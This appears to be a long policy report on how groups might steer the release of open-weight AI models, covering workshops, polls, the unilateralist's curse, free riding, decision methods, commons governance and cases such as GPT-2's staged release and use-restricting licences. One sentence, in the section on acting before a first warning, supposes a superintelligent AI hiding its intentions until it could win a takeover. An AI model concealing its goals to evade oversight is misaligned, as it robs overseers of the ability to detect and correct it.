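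The participants produced a way of describing openness. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) divide an AI system into parts, including data, code, weights, hardware and the product that people see. For each part, a developer can ask how open it is and what licence, documentation and safeguards come with it. They deliberately did not say which parts a developer must open.

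They agreed on a few mild points, for example that access to code is not enough to inspect or reproduce a model, and that models should be more culturally diverse. Their much longer list of controversies includes whether developers should release models in stages, what checks should come first, and what to do about safeguards that users can remove.

The meeting also did not settle whether to judge openness on a scale, by a score or as a yes or no. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI participates in Columbia Convening on openness and AI; first readouts available* says the Initiative favours a yes-or-no judgement. A scale helps a developer think through its options, but a regulator who exempts open models from a rule has to set a cutoff.

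A second workshop, held in San Francisco in November 2024, dealt with safety. Twelve people spent six weeks writing a 40-page background paper, and more than 45 people then met in person. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes the results, which include a research agenda and a survey of filters that check a model's inputs and outputs.

The San Francisco workshop was more practical, partly because its organisers had already sided with openness. The series it belonged to began in 2023 with a letter, signed by more than 1,800 people, that called openness "an antidote not a poison". Participants asked how to make open systems safer. Their answers suit a company that wants to deploy a model responsibly, but do little to stop somebody who downloads the same model and runs it without the filter.

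### Planning for two futures

In July 2026, the Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust invited 46 leaders to Washington and gave them two versions of the year 2030. The Partnership is a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together. Its *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026) describes the aim as finding "no-regrets" actions, which are worth starting in 2026 whichever future arrives. The organizers did not ask the leaders which version they preferred.

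In the "Slow" future, AI improves at a decreasing rate and mostly affects office work. More people have irregular incomes or too few hours, but unemployment figures do not rise enough to alarm governments. In the "Fast" future, AI and robotics advance so quickly that jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and most of the gains go to people who own assets. Participants revised a starter list of proposals in small groups and voted for the most promising ones.

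Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) lists open-source models trained on local data and in local languages among the better-supported proposals from the workshop's discussions of global impacts. Its list from the American discussions includes taxes, collective bargaining and unemployment insurance, but no open models. The United States has less need of them because its own companies lead the field and its main language is English.

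This support is for a modest goal, since a government can adapt an existing open model to a local language without any open model reaching the frontier. Participants still disagreed about what openness means for access, sovereignty and safety.

The two-future test also revealed disagreements that a single optimistic vision could have hidden. American participants generally wanted more job training in both futures, while those in the global discussions were more likely to think it suited the slow future. Many participants feared that none of their proposals was big enough for the fast future. This is a general weakness of looking for actions that help in every future, because such actions may still be far too small for the worst one.

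Participants in the global discussions objected most strongly to pausing AI agents already in use so that people could review their effects. They thought it made more sense to deal with the risks before deployment. Their argument applies even more strongly to open models.

### Scenarios written from interviews

The Foresight Institute gave its participants less control. It chose its two pathways first, because people often mentioned them but seldom worked them out in detail. Petrini and Erkers then interviewed experts, wrote the scenarios and revised them after several rounds of written comments. The institute names 13 contributors for each pathway and says they do not necessarily endorse the result.

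Two writers can make the steps of a story fit together better than a roomful of people working with sticky notes can. But *Co-Creating the Future with AI* (Persson, Amann and colleagues) calls this kind of writing a "black box" for the people who supply the ideas, who see only what goes in and what comes out.

Persson and colleagues tried to involve participants more closely in Borås, a Swedish city planning its future recycling system. Ten managers from the municipal energy and environmental company worked through seven themes and had to choose one direction for each. They decided, for instance, whether individuals, producers or the public sector would handle most of the waste. ChatGPT then wrote the scenarios from their choices while the managers listened to a presentation, so they still took no part in the writing.

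That forced choice would be useful in workshops on open AI. A group that had to choose between "compulsory" and "conditional" would need to argue, or at least vote, and the organisers would learn which of the two principles people give up.

### What the wider public has said

All the workshop participants were invited. Opinion polls reach more typical people, though the main recent ones are about AI in general. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slow. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 people, found that 89% want independent reviewers to examine the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% want the federal government to be able to block a risky one.

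These answers could support pausing before weights are released, but they could also support openness. Someone who wants independent review may think publishing the weights is the best way to get it. Verasight's respondents also distrusted the companies. Asked about industry-drafted regulations, 43% said these mainly benefit the companies and only 9% said they mainly protect the public. People with that view might not want a few closed developers to control AI.

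Like the workshop participants, members of the public want things that may conflict. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults, most respondents wanted AI development to slow down but also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

Specialists have answered more direct questions. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a poll in which AI experts split over whether to ban future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. The wording may have favored a yes, so some who said no may have doubted that a ban would work. For *MusGO* (2025), researchers asked people who study AI-generated music which parts of a model matter for openness. About 78% fully agreed with the proposed standard for code and 67% with the one for training data, where another 30% agreed "somewhat." Training data was also a sticking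 point in the dispute over the Open Source Initiative's definition.

*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examines the views of users on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people interested in running models themselves. The forum's purists defend a strict meaning of "open source" but disagree about what it requires. Its pragmatists care more about what they can do with a release. Some members thought companies published weights partly to make later regulation pointless. If they are right, developers have been settling the question of compulsory or conditional openness outside the workshops.

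A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen residents hear evidence, discuss it for several days and make recommendations, could fill the gap between polls and expert workshops. Its members could consider questions that are hard to fit into one sentence of a poll, such as how many months they would delay a free medical assistant so that hospitals could first repair their computer systems. No such assembly appears to have taken up open models so far.

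### Who took part and who wrote it up

Of the 75 people who registered for Smith and colleagues' workshop, 41 worked mainly in academia, 15 in non-profits or civil society, 11 in industry, seven in government and one at a foundation. Most lived in the United States, and the others lived in Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico, Nigeria and Britain. None lived in China, whose companies supply most of the strongest open models. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not represent the worldwide open-source community and that the recruitment method may have affected the findings.

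The first Columbia Convening drew a still narrower group. Of the 44 participants Mozilla lists, 11 had a post or fellowship with Mozilla or one of its ventures, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The second convening included people from Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, but François and colleagues say that the communities most affected by AI harms still have too few ways to take part. Mozilla also helped fund Smith and colleagues' workshop, and its support may have attracted people who shared its long-standing commitment to openness.

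The analysis adds another layer of selection. The researcher who led the coding of Smith and colleagues' notes, sorting them into themes, had also helped lead the workshop and sat on its steering committee. The co-authors who discussed the coding had also taken part. They knew what people had meant by hurried phrases on sticky notes, but their own hopes for the workshop may have affected the coding.

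The four tensions overlap, since the first, second and fourth all concern whether openness is enough. Another team might have found more or fewer. A simple check would be to give the anonymised notes to researchers who had not attended and compare the themes they find with these four.

The published results also don't show how many people held each view. The note that called openness compulsory could have reflected the view of one person or of forty. Smith and colleagues do not claim to measure opinion, and they suggest that large surveys could do so. Their study is good evidence that people who broadly favour openness have these disagreements.

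### Choices that cost nothing

None of the groups in Smith and colleagues' workshop had to spend a limited budget or choose between their own proposals. Participants could ask for public computing centres, education, pay for contributors and environmental protection without deciding which to fund first. Their technical knowledge also varied considerably, and groups sometimes gave up detail so that everybody could follow. Persson and colleagues note a related risk that participants who do not know a field well may imagine futures with little connection to how it works.

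Role-play can make the downsides more vivid. At Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), people acted out AI negotiations between the United States and China. They found that they could not negotiate abroad until they had agreed on a position at home. They also came to think that the best time for diplomacy might be when the United States had an advantage, because China would then have the most to gain from talking. In a similar game about open models, players could take the roles of a developer with a strong model, a hospital with old software, and a foreign competitor about to publish, and they would have to respond to one another, though they might still choose badly.

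### What happened to the results

Organisers often claim influence that is hard to check. François and colleagues say that their recommendations "informed" the AI summit that France held in February 2025. The Columbia Institute of Global Politics describes the second convening as an official event leading up to that summit, so French officials had ample opportunity to see the results. But "informed" could mean that the recommendations changed a decision or only that officials received them.

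Basdevant and colleagues offer something more definite. When the US Commerce Department asked for comments on open models in 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla all referred to the first convening in their replies. All four had sent people to it, so the replies show that participants used the work, but not that it persuaded anyone new. In *Exploring openness in AI*, the Open Source Initiative welcomed the proceedings as an addition to its own process. Five months later it published a yes-or-no definition, the approach it had favoured before the convening.

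The clearest case of government use concerns jobs. The Partnership on AI says that the US Department of Labor drew on the Partnership's 2023 guidelines for sharing AI's benefits when it wrote its own principles in 2024. The Partnership planned to publish recommendations from the July workshop by the end of 2026, after further consultation.

Smith and colleagues' proposals have been public only since June, and no government or developer appears to have adopted them as a programme. There may also be no obvious group to carry them out. Persson and colleagues warn that decision-makers rarely act on a scenario unless they feel it is theirs. In Borås, the people who chose the ingredients also ran the recycling service, and the facilitators used their notes to start a roadmap for the company. The participants in the open AI workshops mostly had to persuade other people to act.

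## The theory of choosing together

A group can agree on a future for open AI and still fail to reach it, because a single developer can publish a model that all the others have agreed to hold back. Suppose 20 companies can each build a model that would help criminals more than it helps anybody else. If 19 keep theirs closed and one publishes, everyone gets the ability anyway, and the 19 have given up customers for a short delay. Keeping a good open model up to date has the opposite problem, because many people have to contribute and each would rather leave the work to the others.

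### The unilateralist's curse

A bad release can happen even if every developer is careful and public-spirited. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagined several agents who each want to take an action only if it is good for everyone. Each agent's estimate of the action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful, each agent has some probability p of mistaking it for a good one. With N agents whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake and acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

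If 20 developers each have a 5% chance of releasing a model that should stay closed, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With five developers it would be 23%, and with 100 it would be over 99%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Even if the average developer judges the model correctly, the most optimistic one determines whether it is released, much as the winner of an auction may be the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

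Only a handful of companies now release open models near the frontier, which limits the unilateralist's curse, but falling costs will let more developers reach any given level of ability. If each of 20 developers independently has a 10% chance of making a bad release, the chance of at least one bad release is 88%. Commercial pressure can also raise each developer's chance of making one.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that institutions often contain the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most when disasters are rare, the field is poorly regulated and the technology is new, and that all three are true of future AI. Open weights also have no equivalent of the later trials, since nobody can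 withdraw them if the first users discover a danger.

### Shared tests and shared information

In practice, developers' errors are not independent, because they read the same research and often use the same tests. If all 20 relied on a single test that wrongly cleared a dangerous model 5% of the time, the chance that at least one would release it would fall from 64% to 5%. If they formed four groups of five, with a separate test for each group, the chance would be 19%. But when the single test failed, all 20 would be wrong, so a vote among them would not catch the mistake.

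Pooling independent judgements works better than acting alone because errors can cancel out. Suppose five developers each estimate the value of releasing a model whose true value is −1, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, as Bostrom and colleagues assume. If each acts alone, the chance of a harmful release is about 58%. If they follow a majority vote, it is about 3%. If they act on the average of their estimates, it is about 1%.

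Developers may not be able to share so freely, because explaining why a model is dangerous can teach people how to misuse it, and competitors keep many of their test results secret. A developer can still correct for the curse on its own by releasing a model only if it estimates that the benefits clearly outweigh the harms. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, explains that a developer's choice matters only if nobody else releases the model. If the others have all held back, they presumably think it harmful, which is a reason to hold back too. But if everybody reasons this way, the developer can't infer what the others think from their restraint, and has only its own judgement again.

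The stable solution is for each agent to act on a favourable judgement only some of the time. If there are 15 agents and each is right 75% of the time, each should act on a favourable judgement with a probability of about 15%. The chance that somebody releases a harmful model then falls from almost 99% to about 43%, but the chance that nobody releases a good one rises to 18%. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so agents do far better by talking to each other than by being cautious on their own.

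### Votes, vetoes and dissenters

A community could overcorrect by requiring every developer's consent before a release. If each of 20 developers had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a good model, at least one would block it 64% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse and compare it to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

A majority vote reduces both kinds of mistake, but someone has to decide who votes. Limiting the vote to developers who can build the model leaves out the public, who would suffer most of the harm, and developers who chose not to build it because they thought it dangerous. If a developer that will publish regardless of the result gets a vote, it can influence everyone else without giving anything up.

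Many people also owe their good reputations to defying a majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They admit that deferring to the group might not have improved history overall, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies often had too little independent action for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes their admission central to its criticism. Its case is strongest for releases that expose what a powerful company would rather hide, and much weaker for models that could help to start an epidemic, because one mistake could outweigh many successes.

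### Paying for what everyone can use

Suppose 50 cities would each gain $3 million a year from an open model for public services, and keeping it up to date costs $60 million a year. If they share the cost equally, each pays $1.2 million and ends up $1.8 million better off. But a city that pays nothing can download the same model and keep the full $3 million. If every city reasons this way, nobody pays and each city misses out on the $1.8 million it would have gained by sharing the cost.

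This is free riding, which differs from the unilateralist's curse because every city knows exactly what the model is worth and the failure comes from conflicting interests. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, points out that looking after data, writing documentation and hosting files take labour and money, even when people can copy the weights freely. He thinks the richest users benefit most from this work and contribute least to it.

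Restraint has the same problem. A developer that withholds a dangerous model loses all the revenue from it, while everyone shares the safety benefit. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the same argument about preparing for accidents. A few organisations bear the costs and the benefits are spread thinly over society, so Mengesha expects companies to prepare too little.

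### Comparing actions when the future is unknown

Even a group that could act together would have to act before it knew which future was coming. It could choose by scoring each action in several possible futures. The table below scores three actions in three of the six futures. Each cell shows points for liberty (people's freedom to use, study and change models) minus points for harm. The scores only illustrate the method.

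| Action | Defensive decentralised development | Open majority behind a closed frontier | Unmanaged spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release strong models at once | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 14 = −4 |
| Give defenders early access, then release | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 8 − 9 = −1 |
| Keep the strongest models closed | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 7 = −3 |

Closing the group's own models still leaves 7 points of harm in unmanaged spread because other developers publish theirs.

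The expected value of an action is its average score, weighted by how likely each future is. If the three futures have chances of 30%, 50% and 20%, immediate release scores 0.3 × 9 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.2 × (−4) = 5.4. Early access scores 4.9, and keeping models closed scores 2.1. By this method, the group should release immediately.

A group can use minimax regret without assigning probabilities to the futures. An action's regret in a given future is how far its score falls short of the best action's score there, and the group chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. Immediate release has a largest regret of 3, because it scores −4 in unmanaged spread, where early access scores −1. The largest regret is 2 for early access and 5 for keeping models closed, so the group should choose early access. A drawback is that the answer would be the same even if unmanaged spread had a one-in-a-million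 chance of happening.

The choice also depends on how much people care about liberty and harm. Under both methods, immediate release wins if the group doubles the points for liberty. If it doubles the points for harm instead, early access wins, and if it quadruples them, keeping the strongest models closed wins. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore prefer different options, and better forecasts would not settle their disagreement.

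The table also leaves out the group's own effect on which future occurs. Releasing strong models could make unmanaged spread more likely. If immediate release raised that chance from 20% to 30% and lowered the chance of an open majority behind a closed frontier by the same 10 points, the expected value of immediate release would fall to 4.3 and early access would be the better choice.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) compares how quickly different people could find a substitute for a model that its developer withheld. A state's hackers may steal or copy one within months, while a small charity waits for years. Withholding the model would then delay the defender more than the attacker. Release is not necessarily better, however, because unskilled criminals have few substitutes and would gain a great deal from an open model.

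Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions. Open release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, closed access in 18% and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%. He warns that these percentages are not probabilities. When he widened the range of assumptions, closed access was best in 32% of cases, almost level with open release with safeguards.

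In Commey's equations, early access helps defenders only if they finish their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start works only 11% of the time. Extending it indefinitely barely helps, because attackers usually finish first. This supports the earlier conclusion about Project Glasswing that defenders need to make repairs faster as well as get the model sooner.

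### Signposts and triggers

The group can postpone part of the choice by agreeing on signposts and triggers. A signpost is a measurement that indicates which future is arriving, such as how many months open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. A trigger is the value at which an agreed action begins. For example, developers could agree to give defenders two months' early access if the lag falls below three months while a typical hospital still takes more than 30 days to install updates.

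A community can agree on a trigger more easily before anyone knows whose model it will affect. A developer that has just spent $500 million on a model has a strong reason to dispute the test that would delay its release. A trigger also leaves open whether to release a model, unlike a promise to publish whatever happens. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues against such promises because publication is irreversible.

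The trigger must leave enough time to act. If an open model matches a closed one after four months, and defenders need six months to prepare, they have to start two months before the closed model gains the dangerous ability. A test on the finished closed model would come too late, so the signpost has to appear earlier, such as rapid improvement on simpler tasks.

An earlier signpost is also more likely to be wrong. Suppose five of the next 100 releases are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag four dangerous models and nine or ten harmless ones, so about 70% of the alarms would be false. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up. He also cites climate experiments in which players who did not know how close they were to disaster stopped contributing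 enough to prevent it, even though they wanted to cooperate.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to specific crises. Some might put up money they would lose if they failed to act. He expects companies to resist, because vagueness leaves them more room to bargain. At the Partnership on AI workshop, some groups wanted triggers that would automatically expand unemployment insurance and similar support. Others replied that governments have historically made such policies only after a crisis forced them to.

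### Whether to act before the first warning

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander argues that people should push for early action only where acting after the first warning would be too late. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one begins. He also considers supporters of open weights powerful and sure they are right. He therefore expects a campaign for an early ban to use up all of safety advocates' influence and still fail.

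By this rule, advocates should act early against a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it could win, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years. Advocates should not campaign early against criminal hacking, because he expects governments to respond once it first causes damage.

Biology is harder because, as Alexander admits, there might be no small attack in time to serve as a warning. In the earlier illustration, the chance of no warning was 5% with slow progress and 47% with fast progress. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening if there is no warning, and would do 100 times as much harm as acting early. Leaving aside the harm done by the warning attack itself, the expected harm from waiting is then half the harm from acting early if progress is slow, and almost five times as much if it is fast.

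The rule therefore depends on how likely a warning is to come in time. For biology, nobody knows the speed of progress well enough to say. If governments responded to hacking by banning open weights altogether, as Alexander expects, the ban would also cover biology. But they might instead improve network security without restricting models with knowledge of virology.

The rule is sound advice about political effort, but it doesn't justify delaying cheap measures that few people oppose, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. A parliament could also compromise between acting early and waiting by deciding now which measures the first AI-assisted attack would trigger. It could then write a narrow law calmly, leaving a panicked government less room to ban far more than necessary.

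### Pledges that depend on other people

Someone who fears being the only one to pay, or the only one to hold back, can make a conditional pledge. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of Kickstarter, where backers pay only if a project reaches its funding target. Similarly, the 50 cities could each promise $1.2 million a year only if all the others do. A city could no longer free ride, because its refusal would cancel the deal.

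Requiring all 50 makes the deal fragile, however. If each city has a 5% chance of refusing for some unrelated reason, such as a local election, all 50 sign only 8% of the time. If the deal needs only 40 cities, each paying up to $1.5 million, it almost always survives these refusals. But up to ten cities can free ride, and every city has a reason to hope it will be one of them.

Developers could make similar pledges to withhold a model as long as others do. Suppose 17 of the 20 developers agree to obey a majority vote. The danger then comes almost entirely from the three who stay out. If each of them still has a 5% chance of a bad release, the overall chance falls from 64% to 14%. But developers who refuse to join are probably keener to publish. If their chance is 30% each, the overall chance is 66%, slightly above the original 64%, so the pledge needs these reluctant developers to join too.

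Members also need to know that the others are keeping their word. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause in frontier AI between two rival countries. The pause can last until the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs either country more than that country gains from cooperating. The pause becomes harder to sustain over time because growing computing power lets a secret project reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other country less time to respond. In Gan's example, the pause can last about 19 months. If both countries do matching safety research that each can verify, it can last about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32.

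A pledge not to publish models is easier to monitor than a pause in development, because any breach is public. But nobody can undo a breach, so monitors would have to notice preparations for one in time to prevent it. Countries would need less monitoring if restraint served their own interests, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a moratorium on superintelligence would serve them under certain conditions.

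*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that binding commitments can prevent people from changing course in an emergency and can make extortion easier. For example, if a developer could bind itself to publish a dangerous model unless its competitors paid, its threat would be very credible.

### Ostrom's principles and what makes weights different

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gains from adding an animal while everyone bears the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many communities avoid this by making and enforcing their own rules. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, reports laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous people took too much from a shared resource, but took less once they could talk. It also cites studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around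 the world in which governments did not always manage these resources better than the people who used them.

Ostrom identified eight principles that long-lasting institutions for shared resources tend to follow. The table below suggests how a group that maintains open models might apply them.

| Principle | A version for open models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A consortium defines its members and what they share | Outsiders can copy the weights |
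| Rules that suit local conditions and link benefits to contributions | Large commercial users pay more for upkeep | They can use the current model without paying |
| A say for the people affected | Users help to decide what the group trains next | Victims of misuse could live anywhere |
| Monitoring by people who answer to the users | Members audit data, tests and energy use | Nobody can see what happens on private copies |
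| Penalties that start small and increase | A warning, then less support or computing time | An offender keeps the model it has |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | An arbitrator rules on licences | Users live under many legal systems |
| Governments that respect the right to organise | The law recognises cooperatives and shared licences | Export rules can override the group's decisions |
| Several levels of organisation | Local groups adapt models and regional bodies run the computers | Decisions may take longer than a model stays current |

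Using a model's weights does not deplete them, unlike the fish in a fishery or the trees in a forest. The millionth copy of a model is as good as the first. People who share a model therefore have to worry about upkeep and misuse rather than overuse.

Ostrom's principles suit the upkeep of a shared model fairly well. A group can't take the current model away from a free rider, but it can deny them support, computing time and early access to the next one. Garrido-Merchán considers penalties among the least developed parts of shared AI projects, which often have no option short of expelling a member. He also argues that sharing only the weights is fragile, because whoever controls the data and computers can keep the next model closed.

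The principles work much less well for misuse. Overfishing hurts the people who fish, so they have a reason to watch each other, while most victims of a misused model are strangers to the people using it. A small fine for a first offence makes sense in a fishery because one broken quota seldom ruins it and the stock can recover. But a single release of a dangerous model could do most of its damage before any penalty applied.

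Many of the communities Ostrom studied also had generations to adjust their rules, whereas a model is out of date within a year or so. The computers, data and staff behind a series of models last longer than any one model, and a group can deny access to them to a member who breaks the rules. Ostrom's principles therefore apply better to these resources than to the model weights.

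## What attempts at steering have achieved

A group that shares computers can deny access to a member who breaks its rules. People who have tried to steer open AI have rarely had anything comparable to withhold. Mostly they have delayed releasing their own models, or written terms and definitions that others could ignore.

### GPT-2 in instalments

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam, or to impersonate others online. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. During those months, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with four outside research institutions.

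Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version half its size, which was already public, scored 6.72, so publishing the full model would add little. OpenAI also built a program that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. In November the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's plan could not bind other developers. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had copied the full model and would publish his copy, but he changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI and others. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy, made with about $50,000 of computing time. As the unilateralist's curse predicts, a single holdout was enough to undermine the delay. For about the last ten weeks of it, OpenAI was withholding a model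 that anyone could replace with a near equivalent.

Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any harm. The full model caused no obvious wave of fake news once it was public, so it was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. If it had been dangerous, the delay would have given people about six months to prepare.

Companies have kept the idea of staged release. Özcan and colleagues note that OpenAI cited safety when it postponed its next open language model in July 2025. Thinking Machines has published a plan, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. According to SmarterX, the company would first offer access through a service it monitors, widen access only when the evidence supports it, and finally publish the weights.

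This plan improves on the release of GPT-2, because OpenAI could not take back any version it had published, while Thinking Machines can withdraw its model at any point before the last step. But both plans depend on the goodwill of the company releasing the model, which may not last if a competitor publishes first.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

BigScience, a research project with more than a thousand participants, tried to control how its language model BLOOM was used instead of when it was released. In 2022 it published BLOOM under a licence with 13 forbidden uses, including giving medical advice and spreading falsehoods to harm people. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must impose the same restrictions. BigCode, a related project, used a similar licence for its programming model StarCoder in 2023 and added a ban on making malware. The image generator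 Stable Diffusion also came with a licence of this kind. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff et al., 2024) reports that roughly 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023.

These licences nominally bind everyone who downloads the model, but the terms often get lost in practice. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) traced models into the software projects that use them. In 35.5% of these moves, the project dropped restrictive terms by applying a more permissive licence. If a third of people dropped the terms at every step, fewer than a third of copies would still carry them after three steps.

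Enforcement is harder still, because a developer first has to learn of the breach. Meta's licence forbade military use of Llama, yet in 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had built a tool on Llama. The evidence came from the researchers' own papers, without which Meta might never have known. Once Meta did know, it could not take the model back. Özcan and colleagues conclude that licences offer little practical security once the weights are public.

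No developer appears to have gone to court over a use that its licence forbids. A court might not accept that copyright covers model weights, since a training algorithm sets their values rather than a person. In that case the licence would work only as a contract with people who had agreed to it.

A forbidden-use licence influences companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it is a poor defence against criminals. A medical supplier, for example, would hesitate to build on BLOOM, which has such a licence. These licences also put off some honest users, which may be why many developers avoid them. The Manhattan Institute reports that 81% of Chinese open releases above 20 billion parameters, and 29% of American ones, carry an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, both of which allow any use. DeepSeek listed forbidden uses in its earlier licence but released R1 under the MIT licence.

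BigCode had more success when it let programmers check, before it trained StarCoder, whether their code was in the training data and ask for its removal. These removals changed the model itself and did not depend on the good behaviour of anyone who later downloaded it.

### Making the definition of open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative says that BLOOM and StarCoder2 would probably meet its definition of open-source AI if their developers changed the licences. The definition requires that people be free to use a model for any purpose, so a model whose licence forbids harmful uses does not qualify, even if a community added that restriction in an attempt to release the model responsibly.

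The Open Source Initiative wanted to stop companies from deciding for themselves what counted as "open source" AI. It began consulting on AI in 2022 and developed its Open Source AI Definition through public drafts, an online forum, and meetings in several countries. Early in 2024, volunteers formed four working groups, each of which studied one system: Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia or the image-recognition software OpenCV. They voted on which parts of the system a person would need in order to use, study, modify and share it. The Initiative used the results in its drafts, and its board approved the final version that October.

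Critics objected to this procedure as well as to the treatment of training data. The volunteers were self-selected, and a vote is ill suited to determining whether someone can study a model without its data. Kühn also complained that the Initiative, by starting from existing systems, had fitted the definition to them. Carlo Piana, who chaired the Initiative's board, defended the process as thorough and fair.

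The dispute continued into the Initiative's 2025 board election. Kühn and Richard Fontana, an open source lawyer, ran on repealing the definition. The Initiative disqualified them after the vote because they had not signed its board agreement as written. It did not publish how many votes they had received, so members never learned how much support there was for repeal.

The Initiative cannot enforce its definition because it does not own "open source" as a trademark. It can only say publicly that a company is misusing the term. Meta said it disagreed with the definition and continued to call Llama open source. No major developer appears to have published its training data or dropped a restriction in order to comply.

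The definition has had some effect on language. For example, Willison praised Moonshot for calling Kimi K3 only "open weight". It could have more effect if someone with money or legal authority adopted it. Smith and colleagues cite research that treats definitions of openness as tools of governance, because they shape regulation and liability. So far, the European Union has written its own test instead.

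### Openness in tiers

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), conceded that developers lose control of weights on release but rejected prohibition as the answer. They did not say which weights are safe to release, as the Hindustan Times opinion article *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe* points out.

Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations, propose a way to decide. Their tiered release would work roughly as follows:

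1. Government AI safety institutes and outside specialists agree on tests for particular threats and on the results that would count as too dangerous.
2. The developer tests its model and makes a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that release would be safe enough.
3. If the model stays below the danger thresholds, anyone may download it. Özcan and colleagues expect most models to qualify, and existing ones could stay available.
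4. If it exceeds them but would be valuable to science, approved researchers may download it, much as they now apply to use the medical records in UK Biobank. Others could experiment in a "sandbox", which lets people work with the model without obtaining its weights.
5. If no form of release is safe, the developer keeps the model closed. It could move to a more open tier later if safeguards improved.

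The common tests matter most because companies now apply very different standards. In May 2025 Anthropic put extra protections on its closed model Claude Opus 4 because it thought the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open model R1, updated the same month, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. The index did not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been safer, but nobody had tested both models against a shared threshold.

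Limiting downloads to approved users has already failed once. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody posted the weights publicly. A sandbox avoids this problem because nobody receives the weights, but researchers then depend on the developer for access, which is much of what people dislike about closed models.

The most serious objection is that a developer elsewhere can ignore the tiers. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian (2026), argues that a closed company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the dangerous people were never customers. He exaggerates, since criminals do open accounts with closed services and companies do shut them. But he is right that most companies releasing the strongest open weights are outside the US government's reach.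 To address this, Özcan and colleagues propose that the safety institutes of different countries cooperate, though they acknowledge that the institutes' priorities diverge.

Others suspect the motives behind any such scheme. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. Closed companies would benefit from more scrutiny of open ones. The tiers reduce this danger by having public institutes set the thresholds, but don't remove it, because vetting users and running sandboxes costs money that a small developer may not have.

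An article in Tech Policy Press, replying to the wider campaign against restrictions, argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that every developer should have to reduce foreseeable risks, whether or not it publishes the weights. The blogger thezvi adds in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any model and prevent catastrophes. Tiered rules that never blocked a release would be pointless, so supporters of a tiered system have to defend its refusals openly, including those that turn out to have been unnecessary.

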